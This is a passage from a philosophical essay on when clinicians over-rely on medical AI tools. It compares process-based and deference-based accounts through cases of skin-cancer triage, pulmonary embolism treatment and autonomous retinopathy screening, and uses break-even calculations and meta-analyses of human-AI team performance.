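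Looking at the patient doesn't guarantee that a clinician will pass the test. Janhonen and colleagues recall that doctors once used radiation to shrink "enlarged" thymus glands in infants, mistakenly believing that these glands blocked the airway and caused sudden deaths. The doctors' idea of a normal gland came from the bodies of poor children, whose glands had shrunk through illness and malnutrition. A second doctor who measured a healthy infant's gland against the same standard would have confirmed the first doctor's error. Similarly, a clinician who learned to judge moles mainly from pictures of pale skin might agree with a tool trained on similar pictures in the cases where the tool fails.

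Goldman's test also gives an odd result for Dr Chen. She assessed the patient and came to suspect cancer, so on the process view she did not over-rely. But if she always defers to the tool, she would have told the patient "benign" whatever she saw, and her statement adds no more evidence than Dr Adams's does. If she judges moles as well as Dr Baker, she is seven times as likely to suspect cancer when a mole is a melanoma as when it is harmless. Her suspicion should then have lowered the odds that the mole was harmless from 882 to 1 to 126 to 1, but she never told the patient about it. A defender of the process view could require that the assessment be able to change what the patient is told. That would make habitual deference over-reliance by definition, without any argument that deferring is a mistake ("The view that deferring to the system can be right").

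The test alone does not show that relaying a tool's advice is wrong. Dr Adams's endorsement adds nothing, but his patient still has the tool's 882 to 1. To show that he did something wrong, a critic needs a reason why the patient was entitled to more than the tool's answer.

### What the patient is led to believe

One such reason is that passing on a result without assessing it misleads the patient about how much it has been checked. When a doctor says "your mole is benign", a patient will normally assume that the doctor has formed that opinion. If the doctor has only read it off a screen, the patient believes in a second judgement that never took place, and she may therefore decide not to ask for another opinion. This explains what is wrong with the doctor's conduct even when the mole is harmless.

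The argument depends on what patients expect, which can change. The AMA cites the ACP's observation that patients may or may not learn that a computer helped to read their electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) or mammogram. If patients came to assume that software reads every mole, a doctor who relayed its answer would not mislead them. That doesn't seem to have happened yet. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP's 2026 paper cites survey data in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of their physician relying on AI.

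The obvious remedy is for the doctor to say "the system says it's benign". Most professional guidance favours some disclosure. The AMA wants doctors to disclose AI that affects decisions at the point of care, though it distinguishes this from formal informed consent. It would also let patients ask for a further review by a licensed clinician, and the WMA would let them ask for a human-only assessment where feasible. The ACP concludes that the newness of AI and patients' concerns about it favour "erring on the side of disclosure".

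Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues against a duty to disclose, in response to writers such as Ursin and colleagues, who hold that staying silent may amount to "a form of deceit". He argues that a hospital should fix an unreliable system or stop using it, and that asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the people who could remove it. He also worries that disclosure could license bad practice, because a clinician who has mentioned the AI may seem to have done all that the patient could ask.

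Hatherley's argument against disclosure does little to excuse Dr Adams, because it concerns decision-support systems, and Hatherley assumes that a clinician is always involved when these are used. He discusses two versions of a patient's right to refuse AI, one covering any use of it and the other covering only diagnosis and planning done entirely by a machine. He objects to the broader right because he thinks it would commit us to letting patients refuse any healthcare practice they had rational concerns about, including the way insurers manage their care. A patient whose doctor merely relays the system's output needs only the narrower right to refuse it.

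His worry about licensing bad practice does apply to Dr Adams. If nobody has shown that the tool can work unchecked, saying where the answer came from doesn't make it safe to pass on. A vague disclosure could even make things worse. "We used AI to help with your diagnosis" is true of Dr Baker, but a patient who heard it from Dr Adams would probably think she had two opinions when she had only one.

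A doctor who says "The software rates this as benign, and I haven't examined it myself" avoids giving the false impression of a second judgement. But as *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues, clinicians vouch, openly or not, for the tools they use, so the doctor still implies that the software is good enough to rely on in this way. Dr Diaz has grounds for implying this and Dr Adams has none, so if both made this disclosure, only Dr Adams would still be misleading a patient.

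### The comparison with laboratory tests

Doctors pass on laboratory results every day without checking them. A GP tells a patient that her potassium is normal without running the sample again, and nobody accuses him of over-reliance. If that is acceptable, relaying a well-tested AI result seems acceptable too.

Some medical students reason this way. In *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding*, Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 German medical students about two imagined AI tools, one that guides surgeons and one that plans treatment for kidney disease. Students who argued as "the one relying" held that good evidence and proper approval are enough to rely on a tool, because some mistakes are inevitable and doctors should choose whatever statistically does the least harm. Those who argued as "the one controlling" also wanted to understand the tool well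 enough to judge its output for the individual patient. Some students combined the two.

A defender of the process view can answer that a potassium level, unlike the conclusion "benign", is evidence the GP still has to interpret. If the level is alarmingly high in a patient who feels well, he may suspect that blood cells burst in the tube and repeat the test. This is a fair reply about numbers, but it fails for a biopsy. A GP who tells a patient that the pathologist found no cancer is relaying a conclusion without having seen the slide.

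The defender can add that the pathologist has seen it and is responsible for the result. But this changes the view to require only that some competent person made the assessment, not necessarily the clinician who speaks to the patient. The revised view seems better. Under it, a GP could pass on a DERM result that a dermatologist had reviewed, but not one that nobody had reviewed. It does not easily account for the potassium result, though, since an automated analyser may produce that without anyone assessing the particular sample.

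The analyser is acceptable because other people have calibrated it and keep testing it. AI tools often lack equivalent evidence, and their errors can fall mainly on certain patients. Janhonen and colleagues cite a study of a commercial tool for detecting breast cancer, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which black patients were 45% more likely than white patients to get a false positive. A clinic that knew only the tool's average accuracy would not know about this difference. Inadequate testing is a good reason to distrust many current tools, but better testing could fix that.

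The two cases also differ in how easily the GP can check. He cannot measure potassium by looking at the patient, and no patient thinks he has, but he can look at a mole in a few seconds. The case for expecting him to glance at the mole is therefore stronger than the case for expecting a second blood test, provided that the glance would catch something (see "Does a clinician's check improve on the system's advice?").

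On balance, the comparison shows that the process view is wrong as a rule for every tool, but it supports Dr Diaz much more than Dr Adams. Clinicians can justifiably pass on a laboratory's results unchecked because of a programme of testing. Dr Adams knows of nothing similar for his tool, so his own assessment is the only safeguard he has reason to think the patient will get.

### When the check becomes a ritual

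Suppose a clinic adopts the WMA's rule and requires a doctor to approve every output. If the tool is nearly always right, the doctor will learn that approval is nearly always correct, and may stop checking the outputs. Janhonen and colleagues report that clinicians can experience verification as needless "rubber stamping", which adds to fatigue. The AMA's 2024 report gives an extreme example from insurance. According to ProPublica, tools used by the US insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average review of 1.2 seconds each.

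A check done only as a formality may be worse than no check. Patients and colleagues take the doctor's name on the result to mean that the doctor has judged the case independently, and a manager who believes this may see less need to test the tool. With an autonomous device, everyone at least knows that no doctor is checking the results.

Defenders of this view can fairly say that a ritual isn't an assessment, so the clinic broke the rule but didn't show that it is wrong. But someone must then tell real checks from rituals, and the records of both may look the same. Time spent is a poor guide, except at extremes like 1.2 seconds, because an experienced dermatologist may need only a moment, while a tired one can stare at a picture without thinking.

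Goldman's test offers a better way to tell. A clinic could mix past cases with deliberately wrong outputs into a doctor's review list and compare how often she approves right and wrong ones. If she approves 97% of the right outputs and 96% of the wrong ones, her approval is almost no evidence that an output is right, however carefully she seems to work. But the clinic can run this audit only with cases whose answers it already knows. The audit would measure error detection, as the experimenters who count outcomes do. It could show how good her checks usually are, but not whether she assessed the patient she saw this morning.

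## The view that deferring to the system can be right

On the process view, Dr Diaz is at fault even though his clinic has tested the tool for unchecked use, while Dr Chen is not, even though she told her patient the opposite of what she had concluded. A third account starts from the quality of the system. On this account, a clinician may adopt a system's verdict, even against her own judgement, when the system is the better source, and she over-relies when she defers without good reason to think it is better.

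Supporters of this account disagree about how far clinicians should defer. Some think the system's advice should replace the clinician's own reasons altogether. Others think she should follow it by default, except under certain conditions.

### The track-record argument

The argument for complete deference was first made about people, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, credits it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if a source is reliably better than you at some kind of question, you will be right most often if you simply adopt its answers. If you give your own view some weight, you will sometimes depart from the better source, and most of those departures will be mistakes. Lange calls the version for machines "AI preemptionism", in which the output replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim rather than adding to them.

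Suppose the source is right on a fraction q of the yes/no questions on which you disagree with it. If you keep your own answer instead of deferring, you gain a right answer with probability 1 − q and lose one with probability q, so on average you lose 2q − 1 right answers. In the thousand cases discussed earlier, q was about 0.83, which gives an average loss of about 0.65 of a right answer per departure.

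The argument works only if, unlike the clinician with the hairy moles, you can't tell in which disagreements you are likely to be right. It also treats every verdict as a yes or no. If both sides report how sure they are, a clinician who is almost certain of cancer could reasonably outweigh a tool that only just favours "benign". Mishra points out in an Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, that some classifiers attach a confidence level to each result. Doctors seldom do, and their figures would need to be as well calibrated as the machine's for the comparison to mean much.

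Lange thinks the argument is especially tempting for AI because a machine doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. But some language models have been inconsistent, changing their answers to multiple-choice questions when researchers reordered the options.

### What its supporters concede

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, apply the argument to doctors. They expect AI systems to surpass human practitioners sooner or later, and hold that doctors will then have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with the system's. A prima facie duty is one that other considerations could outweigh, and they describe one that might. Many of these systems reach their results in ways that nobody can meaningfully follow, so a doctor who defers may be unable to give her patient the reasons for a decision, as patient-centred medicine requires.

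They also allow that a doctor's practical know-how can sometimes excuse her for departing from the system. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object to the word "excuse" because it implies that the doctor's trained eye ranks below the machine and that she has to justify herself whenever she uses it. If the machine is better at answering the question, asking for a justification seems fair, but it would be unfair to refuse to accept "I could feel that the lump was hard" as one.

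Grote and Berens (2020) make a milder case for deferring. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about whether a lesion is cancer and are about equally confident. Since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians, and developers have tested it against them, they say that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice". They concede that it is hard to decide how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its answer. Their case is weaker than the track-record argument because they don't assume that the algorithm is better than the dermatologist. An algorithm that has learned from several experts may also have learned any mistakes they all make.

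Mishra is the most careful of the three about when the comparison is fair. A tool that checks CT scans for lung cancer uses the scan, while the doctor also knows whether the patient smokes and whether the patient's mother had the disease. Mishra suggests that the doctor first form a view from the scan alone, settle any disagreement with the tool on that basis, and then take the other information into account. This keeps that information from being lost when the doctor defers. The doctor still has to read the scan, so the method doesn't help anyone who wants to pass on the tool's result without looking at it.

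The relevant track record is also narrower than the overall accuracy a vendor advertises. Mishra argues that doctors should compare an honest estimate of their own accuracy with the tool's accuracy on the narrowest group of cases for which anyone has measured it, such as one disease or one organ system. One classifier for childhood illnesses did better than junior doctors and worse than senior ones, so whether a paediatrician should defer to it depends partly on how senior she is.

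### Why a more accurate tool can deserve less deference

Overall accuracy can mislead even when it is measured on the right patients. Mishra distinguishes a tool that is strictly superior to a clinician, meaning it is right whenever the clinician is and in some other cases too, from one that is more accurate overall but sometimes wrong where the clinician would have been right.

The clinician in the earlier example is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Tool A is right in those 800 and in another 100. Tool B, the system from that example, is right in 950 but wrong in 40 of the cases she gets right.

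| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in 1,000 cases | 900 | 950 |
| Disagreements with the clinician | 100 | 230 |
| Share of disagreements in which the tool is right | 100% | 83% |

So far she has never been right when she disagreed with tool A, so she should drop her view entirely when they disagree. Tool B is more accurate than tool A, but when she disagrees with it she should keep some doubt and move only most of the way towards its answer. If she can only answer yes or no, she should go with the tool in both cases, because it is more likely to be right than she is. How much doubt she keeps matters a great deal when one mistake is much worse than the other.

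Mishra softens the point for a tool that is strictly superior but only slightly better, and this seems right. If a clinician was right in 800 cases, and the tool was right in those and five more, they would have disagreed only five times. The tool's being right all five times is not much evidence that it will be right the next time they disagree.

Developers rarely publish the figure in the last row of the table. They usually report the tool's accuracy and doctors' accuracy separately, and nobody can work out from those numbers which is more often right when the two disagree. Mishra asks developers to record, for each test case, what the tool and the doctor each concluded and which of them was right. This would take little extra work, since many studies already show the same images to both. Until developers do this, "the tool is more accurate than I am" is a poor reason for Dr Chen to abandon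 a suspicion of cancer.

### Devices that clinicians are meant to relay

All of this assumes that the clinician has a view to give up, but often she has none, and some devices are made for that situation. The best-known ones screen for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar weakens the walls of tiny vessels in the retina until they bulge and bleed, as *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the condition without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back for another test in 12 months.

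In the trial behind the authorisation, the device detected about 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy, missing roughly one in eight, and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. But few family doctors can grade a photograph of a retina, and many patients with diabetes never see a specialist who can. Those patients would get no assessment if their doctor didn't pass on the device's result.

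Clinics are meant to relay this device's results, and its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for its errors when clinics use it as the label directs. The company carries malpractice insurance for this purpose. Under AMA policy, every developer of an autonomous clinical system should do the same. This answers one complaint about substitution, that nobody can say who is responsible for the decision. But it doesn't protect patients' sight, because an insurer can compensate a patient for a missed diagnosis only after she has been harmed.

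Under the label, someone at the clinic also has to question the patient before the photograph is taken. The FDA told doctors not to use the device on patients with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or on those who had already had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. Even in the clearest case where passing on the system's answer is permissible, a person who knows something about the patient decides whether that answer should count.

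A clinician usually has to interpret an AI system's output alongside other information about the patient. Pozzi and colleagues call retinopathy imaging an exception, because the output can be interpreted on its own.

### Three objections to giving up one's own reasons

Lange raises three objections to complete deference. Philosophers first made them about human authorities, and Lange thinks AI makes each of them worse.

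One problem is uncritical deference. No authority considers everything, and a layperson sometimes has a relevant reason that the expert overlooked. A doctor who has seen a system succeed many times may assume that it has already taken her reasons into account, even though it had no access to them. A GP might in this way ignore a patient who says that her mole has doubled in size. This problem counts against the strict form of preemptionism, because someone who has replaced her own reasons with the system's output cannot give the patient's remark any weight.

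Another problem is entrenchment. People who grow up in a community with bad authorities learn to trust them, and deference then keeps them from finding out that the authorities are bad. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself. Lange says AI systems lack these signs of failure. That is true of a system that outputs only a label, but less true of a classifier that reports low confidence or a language model whose output lists its uncertainties. A worse problem in a clinic is that deference can remove the evidence of error. If clinicians accept every "benign" result without taking a biopsy, the tool's record looks clean because nobody has checked those results.

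The last objection is that a doctor who sets her own reasoning aside and gets only a verdict from the system has no reasons for her conclusion. She can't explain it or notice when a new symptom undermines it. A GP who passes on a biopsy result is in much the same position, but she manages because she can ring the pathologist. The objection therefore applies only when the doctor can't get the reasons from anyone else.

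If the system is strictly better and the question is narrow, a person who defers completely will still be right more often, as the track-record argument claims. None of the three shows otherwise, but they do show that people who defer will find it hard to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

### Whether AI can be an authority at all

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, reject the premise that doctors could owe an AI system this kind of deference. They borrow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz's idea that a doctor's authority comes from mastering a good method of inquiry, not from special personal access to the truth. Doctors using medicine's method form hypotheses about causes and test them. Machine learning finds correlations in data and has no independent way to check them against the world. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that AI belongs among a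 doctor's tools as long as doctors want to know why something is so as well as whether it is so.

Alex London observes that doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders without knowing why it works, and that their own judgements can be just as hard to explain. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine at least tries to close such gaps through training, shared procedures and randomised trials, rather than accepting whatever works.

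Their answer does not fully support their conclusion. A randomised trial can show that lithium works without showing how, and a hospital could test a diagnostic tool in the same way. Clinicians also do not always reason from causes when they see patients. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, experienced clinicians recognise a pattern before they think of a mechanism, and a dermatologist who recognises a melanoma on sight is probably doing this.

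Even if AI is only a tool, doctors rely on tools constantly, as the comparison with laboratory tests showed. The useful part of Popowicz's idea is that authority comes from a practice. This suggests looking at who tested the tool, and how well they tested it, when deciding whether to relay a result.

### The pulmonary embolism case

Pozzi and colleagues think examples like the mole, where there is one question and one right answer, have misled philosophers. Their example is a 75-year-old who comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. She has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut before. A scan shows a small blood clot in a small artery of the lung (a pulmonary embolism).

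Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients. Blood thinners are the standard treatment, but they can cause serious bleeding, and small clots like this one may not need them. The guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely.

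PE-TER and Dr Parker have different evidence. PE-TER can compare the patient with many others whose outcomes are known. Dr Parker can see that she is stable, and has heard from her that she had a bad time on blood thinners before and is afraid of bleeding. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against a bleed. Deferring completely to PE-TER would mean ignoring what the patient said.

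Pozzi and colleagues also criticise the opposite policy, which they call the overruling approach. The EU's AI Act and World Health Organization guidance both call for humans to be able to override an AI system, but neither explains when they should. Overruling a good system can hurt people. In 2015 five people suffered serious injuries on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers after staff overrode a computerised safety system. A doctor who simply overrules PE-TER also loses the chance to learn from it. Dr Parker might instead take the recommendation as a reason to think again, and decide on a short course of blood thinners.

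That is sensible medicine, but the case is weaker evidence against deference than it looks. The track-record argument requires a system that is better than the clinician, and Pozzi and colleagues stipulate that PE-TER is only about as good, so the argument doesn't apply. Even if PE-TER were better at predicting clots and bleeds, the argument wouldn't fully succeed. How much risk of bleeding is worth accepting depends on what this patient minds most, and no track record can show that PE-TER is usually right about that.

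The mole is different in both respects. Whether it is a melanoma doesn't depend on the patient's values, and the photograph contains much of the evidence. The case for deference is strongest for narrow factual questions where the system has nearly all the relevant information, and it weakens as the output moves from a diagnosis to a plan. A chatbot's treatment advice is much closer to PE-TER than to a retinal scan.

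### Deferring unless there is a reason not to

Lange's own proposal is to treat the output of a proven system as one strong reason among others. In practice, the user defers to the system unless one of four exceptions applies, in which case the user withholds or reconsiders deference.

| Ground for withholding deference | How it might arise with the mole tool |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system | The mole is under a fingernail, and the tests covered only open skin |
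| There are signs of bias or recurring errors | Several patients with "benign" results have come back with melanoma since the clinic changed its cameras |
| A human or AI source of comparable reliability disagrees | A dermatologist about as accurate as the tool suspects cancer |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The patient says that the mole bled last week |

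The rule deals with the objections fairly well. It now allows for the patient's remark about her mole, and the second ground gives the clinic a reason to look for errors. The rule also fits PE-TER, because the patient's fear of bleeding is something a system might have missed.

But the rule is stricter than the phrase "one reason among others" suggests. If none of the four grounds applies, the user must defer, even if she reads the same evidence differently. A clinician who reaches a different conclusion from the same features as the tool has no ground for rejecting its advice unless she is about as reliable as the tool. Lange is therefore closer to preemptionism than to the view that doctors should weigh everything afresh each time. That may be a strength, since weighing everything afresh brings back the random departures that turned so many right answers into wrong ones.

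Lange applies the default only to systems with sustained accuracy in the domain, a way of checking their reliability over time, and some means for users to detect when an exception applies. Few current systems will easily meet this standard. Narrow imaging tools come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical testing and clinicians can question odd results. Under this rule, doctors should not defer to most of the free apps that trainee GPs use on their own phones.

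Lange also claims that conditional deference maintains doctors' skills, because they must stay alert for exceptions. This seems optimistic, since a doctor who defers in 95 cases out of 100 gets little practice at diagnosis, and watching for exceptions is a different skill.

### Calling a second physician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) offer a simpler condition. If an AI diagnosis contradicts the physician's initial diagnosis, she must get a second opinion from another physician. If it agrees with hers, she doesn't need to do anything more.

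They reason that two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. A machine can't take part in this exchange. The physician can't persuade it or responsibly ignore it, so she alone must justify the final diagnosis. They compare her to a doctor whose trusted colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before the two can discuss it. That doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's view, they say, because he can no longer share responsibility for it.

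The comparison with a colleague seems to support deferring to the system. If the colleague had been right in nearly every such disagreement for twenty years, the clinician would be foolish to disregard his last opinion, and she could adopt it and take responsibility for doing so. Discussion is useful because it tends to show who is right, and a strong enough record can also help show this.

The rule's effect on accuracy depends on who gives the second opinion. In the thousand cases, the clinician and the system agree and are right in 760. They disagree in 230, and a second physician decides those. If she is right in a fraction a of them, the total number of right answers is 760 + 230a. The clinic would get 950 right by always following the system, so the rule improves accuracy only if she is right in more than 83% of the disagreements. A specialist who is right 90% of the time would bring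 the total to 967. A second physician who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the others', would bring it to 944, so asking another GP might make accuracy slightly worse.

The second opinions would also be expensive, with 230 needed for every 1,000 patients. Pozzi and colleagues add that a patient with a pulmonary embolism may need treatment too urgently to wait for one, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment and leave everyone more confused. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule sacrifices much of AI's speed. They make an exception for places with no doctors, where the need for some care outweighs the worry about who is responsible for it.

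In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object to the other half of the rule. They argue that a doctor and a machine can agree and both be wrong, or agree for unrelated reasons, so agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. They point out that if every case then needs a second physician, AI would make diagnosis slower than it was before. They are right that agreement can mislead, but the numbers support treating it differently from disagreement. If their errors are independent, the clinician and the system are right in 760 of the 770 cases where they agree, or 98.7%. When they disagree, even the better of the two is right only 83% of the time. A clinic with few dermatologists should send them the disagreements first.

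The rule can't help with uncritical relay, because it starts from the physician's initial diagnosis, and Dr Adams and Dr Diaz never made one. They will never disagree with the tool, so the rule will never lead them to consult a colleague.

### Evidence that a system is reliable

Both forms of deference require some reason to believe that the system is good. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can have such a reason without seeing how the algorithm works. The usual way to explain an opaque algorithm is to build a simpler program that approximates it, for instance one that shows how the size, shape and colour of a mole lead to the label "melanoma". But the doctor then needs a reason to believe that the simpler program describes the original accurately, which is the same kind of problem she had with the original.

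Under computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Durán (2025) lists formal methods, performance metrics, the competence of the experts involved and the research culture they work in as its sources. Someone deciding whether to trust a skin tool would therefore ask how the developers tested it, on whom, and who has maintained it since, but would not need to examine the layers of the neural network.

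Holm (2023) defends the view that clinicians must have an explanation for the particular output, against the view that validation is enough. Mishra is mostly sceptical about the need for explanations but gives a practical reason to value them. A model can score well by memorising quirks of its training data and then fail on new patients. If an explanation shows that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as a ruler in the photograph, users can see a problem that the score doesn't reveal. This is a good reason for someone to study the explanations before a hospital buys the tool, but a weaker reason for every GP to read one for every mole.

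Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor needs reliable knowledge to be justified in acting, but that this isn't enough, because someone still has to decide what would be good for the patient. Lange's rule covers believing that a mole is probably benign, but not the separate step of deciding to send the patient home.

### The four clinicians under conditional deference

Dr Adams over-relied in both versions of the case. The default in favour of the system applies only when that system has a proven record, and he had no particular reason to think that his tool had one. If the tool is excellent, he was lucky in his choice of clinic, but he still had no grounds for deferring to it.

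Dr Baker's case is easy because she and the tool agree. She had examined the patient, so she was well placed to notice an exception if there had been one.

Whether Dr Chen should defer depends on why she suspects cancer. If she is reacting to the mole's colour and outline, which the camera also recorded, and the tool is more reliable than she is, then none of Lange's grounds applies and she should believe the tool. If the mole felt hard, or looked unlike every other mole on the patient's arm, she knows something that the photograph probably left out, and she should hold back from deferring. The case description doesn't include her reason. Two doctors could therefore both "defer to a more accurate tool against their own view" while only one of them over-relies on it.

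Even if the clinician should have believed the tool, she may have been wrong to tell the patient flatly that the mole was benign. She could have accepted that the tool was probably right and still arranged a biopsy, because missing a melanoma is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Deferring to the tool on the diagnosis would have been reasonable, but her mistake was to assume that this settled what to do. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule she would have asked a colleague, but in this case she couldn't.

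On this account, Dr Diaz seems not to be at fault. He knows that his clinic has validated the tool for this use, he has seen no sign of errors, no expert has disagreed, and he has no evidence that was unavailable to the tool. This conclusion is the account's main attraction for anyone who runs an autonomous service.

### Who checks for exceptions

But he has no such evidence because he didn't look. Lange's fourth ground applies when the user has independent reasons, and a user who avoids the patient is unlikely to have any. A rule that makes deference easier to justify the less the user knows can't be quite right. The conditions should be paired with a duty to find out whether an exception applies, though it isn't obvious that this duty has to fall on the person who delivers the result.

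For the first ground, Dr Diaz mostly doesn't need to do the checking himself. A clinic can list the patients and the parts of the body that the validation covered, and a nurse or a booking form can screen out the rest, as clinics are meant to do with the retinopathy device. Dr Diaz can know that his patient is within the domain if he knows that somebody applied the list.

A single clinician could hardly detect signs of unreliability, however hard she looked. Among 1,000 patients, the illustrative tool from the discussion of Goldman's test returns 883 "benign" results, one of which is a missed melanoma. A doctor who relays 200 "benign" results a year would send home a melanoma about once every four and a half years. If a software update doubled the number of missed melanomas, she would do so about once every two years, and she couldn't distinguish the change from bad luck even if she heard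 about every case. In a regional service that relayed 50,000 "benign" results, the same update would raise the number of missed melanomas from about 57 to about 113. Only an organisation that pools results and follows up patients can discover that the tool has got worse. Jongsma and Sand want doctors to watch for declining accuracy, but for rare errors they can do so only with figures from such an organisation.

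The third ground applies only if someone else gives an opinion. A clinic that never asks a dermatologist to look at "benign" results will never have a dermatologist disagree. The clinic could learn something about the tool's general performance by sending a random sample for a second reading, but that wouldn't help a patient outside the sample.

This leaves evidence about the individual patient, which is the hardest to hand over to an institution. A healthcare assistant can collect part of it with a form, asking every patient whether the mole has grown, bled or itched, and send anyone who says yes to a doctor. But a form can't list everything, and an experienced doctor notices some things that its designer would not think of.

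The clinic could reply that its validation covered exactly this use, so the error rate it accepted already includes the melanomas that a doctor would have caught by asking an extra question. If the validation followed patients through the whole process, this is right, and Dr Diaz has no duty to look for exceptions in each case. He still has to respond to one that turns up. Once a patient tells him that her mole has doubled in size, the average risk of melanoma across all "benign" results is no longer the best estimate of her risk.

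So a clinician who makes no assessment can be justified in believing that no exception applies, but only because other people have looked for one. He also has to trust that they did the work properly, and he should at least know that it exists and what it covers. If a clinic has no exclusion list, no follow-up and no one who asks the patient anything, an assurance that "the tool has been validated" doesn't give Dr Diaz enough reason to believe that no exception applies. Where an assistant takes the photograph and the patient gets the result by letter, the assistant may be the only person who hears that the mole has changed, so the patient's safety can depend on whether the assistant has been told to ask about changes and whom to tell.

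## Does a clinician's check improve on the system's advice?

The three accounts disagree about Dr Diaz partly because they make different assumptions about whether looking at the mole would have helped. His patient lost a useful check if he would have caught melanomas that the tool missed, but she was better off without it if he would mostly have overruled the tool when it was right.

As the earlier example of 1,000 cases showed, a check improves accuracy only if it corrects more outputs than it spoils.

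### The break-even sum

Suppose that 1,000 patients each need a yes/no answer and the system is right in 950 cases. A clinician reviews every output and corrects 25 of the 50 errors. If she also overturns more than 25 of the 950 right outputs (2.6%), the patients would do better with the system alone. If the system is right in only 800 cases and she still corrects half of the errors, that limit rises to 100 of the 800 right outputs (12.5%).

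More generally, if the system is right in a fraction p of cases and the clinician catches a fraction c of its errors, her check raises accuracy only if the share of right outputs she overturns is below c(1 − p) ÷ p. With c at one half, the limits are:

| System's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she catches | Right outputs she can afford to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
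| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

A clinician may therefore be a useful check on the old version of a tool but a harmful one on the new version, even if their medical skill has not declined.

The calculation favors the clinician in one respect, because it assumes a yes/no question, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. When there are twenty possible diagnoses, she also has to find the right one herself.

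### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine they rarely are. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. The system misses 10 of them and raises a false alarm for 40 of the 900 healthy patients, so it is still right in 950 cases. Suppose missing the disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

If the clinician reviews only the 870 "no disease" outputs and catches five of the ten missed cases, she prevents as much harm as 100 false alarms would cause. Her review therefore does no net harm if she raises at most 100 false alarms among the 860 healthy patients the system cleared, or 11.6% of them. If a missed case and a false alarm were equally harmful, the limit would be five false alarms.

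Reviewing the 130 "disease" outputs is much riskier, because 90 of those patients have the disease. If she catches 20 of the 40 false alarms but wrongly sends home one patient who has the disease, that error cancels the gain.

The same clinician can therefore be useful for checking cases the system would not refer and dangerous for checking those it would. This suggests letting clinicians add referrals freely but making it harder for them to cancel one. When DERM runs alone, however, dermatologists review only the suspected cancers. There are good practical reasons for this, since suspected cancers are far fewer and a specialist can take a biopsy before ruling cancer out. But it means nobody checks the cases DERM does not flag, where an over-cautious clinician would do the least damage.

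### How people and systems do together

The broadest evidence on whether real people stay within these limits comes from both medicine and other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results measured in different ways could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

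The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When people identified birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. To score 17 points higher than the AI, people identifying birds must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 pictures. For every 100 hotel reviews, people overturned about four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones.

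Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems plausible. If so, clinicians using a system that is better than they are may also be worse at judging when to intervene, even though this is when they most need that judgement.

The experiments in that analysis date from before mid-2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor that covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the human audits were small. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 results, since few experimenters measured the AI alone. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern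 in sets of studies that barely overlap.

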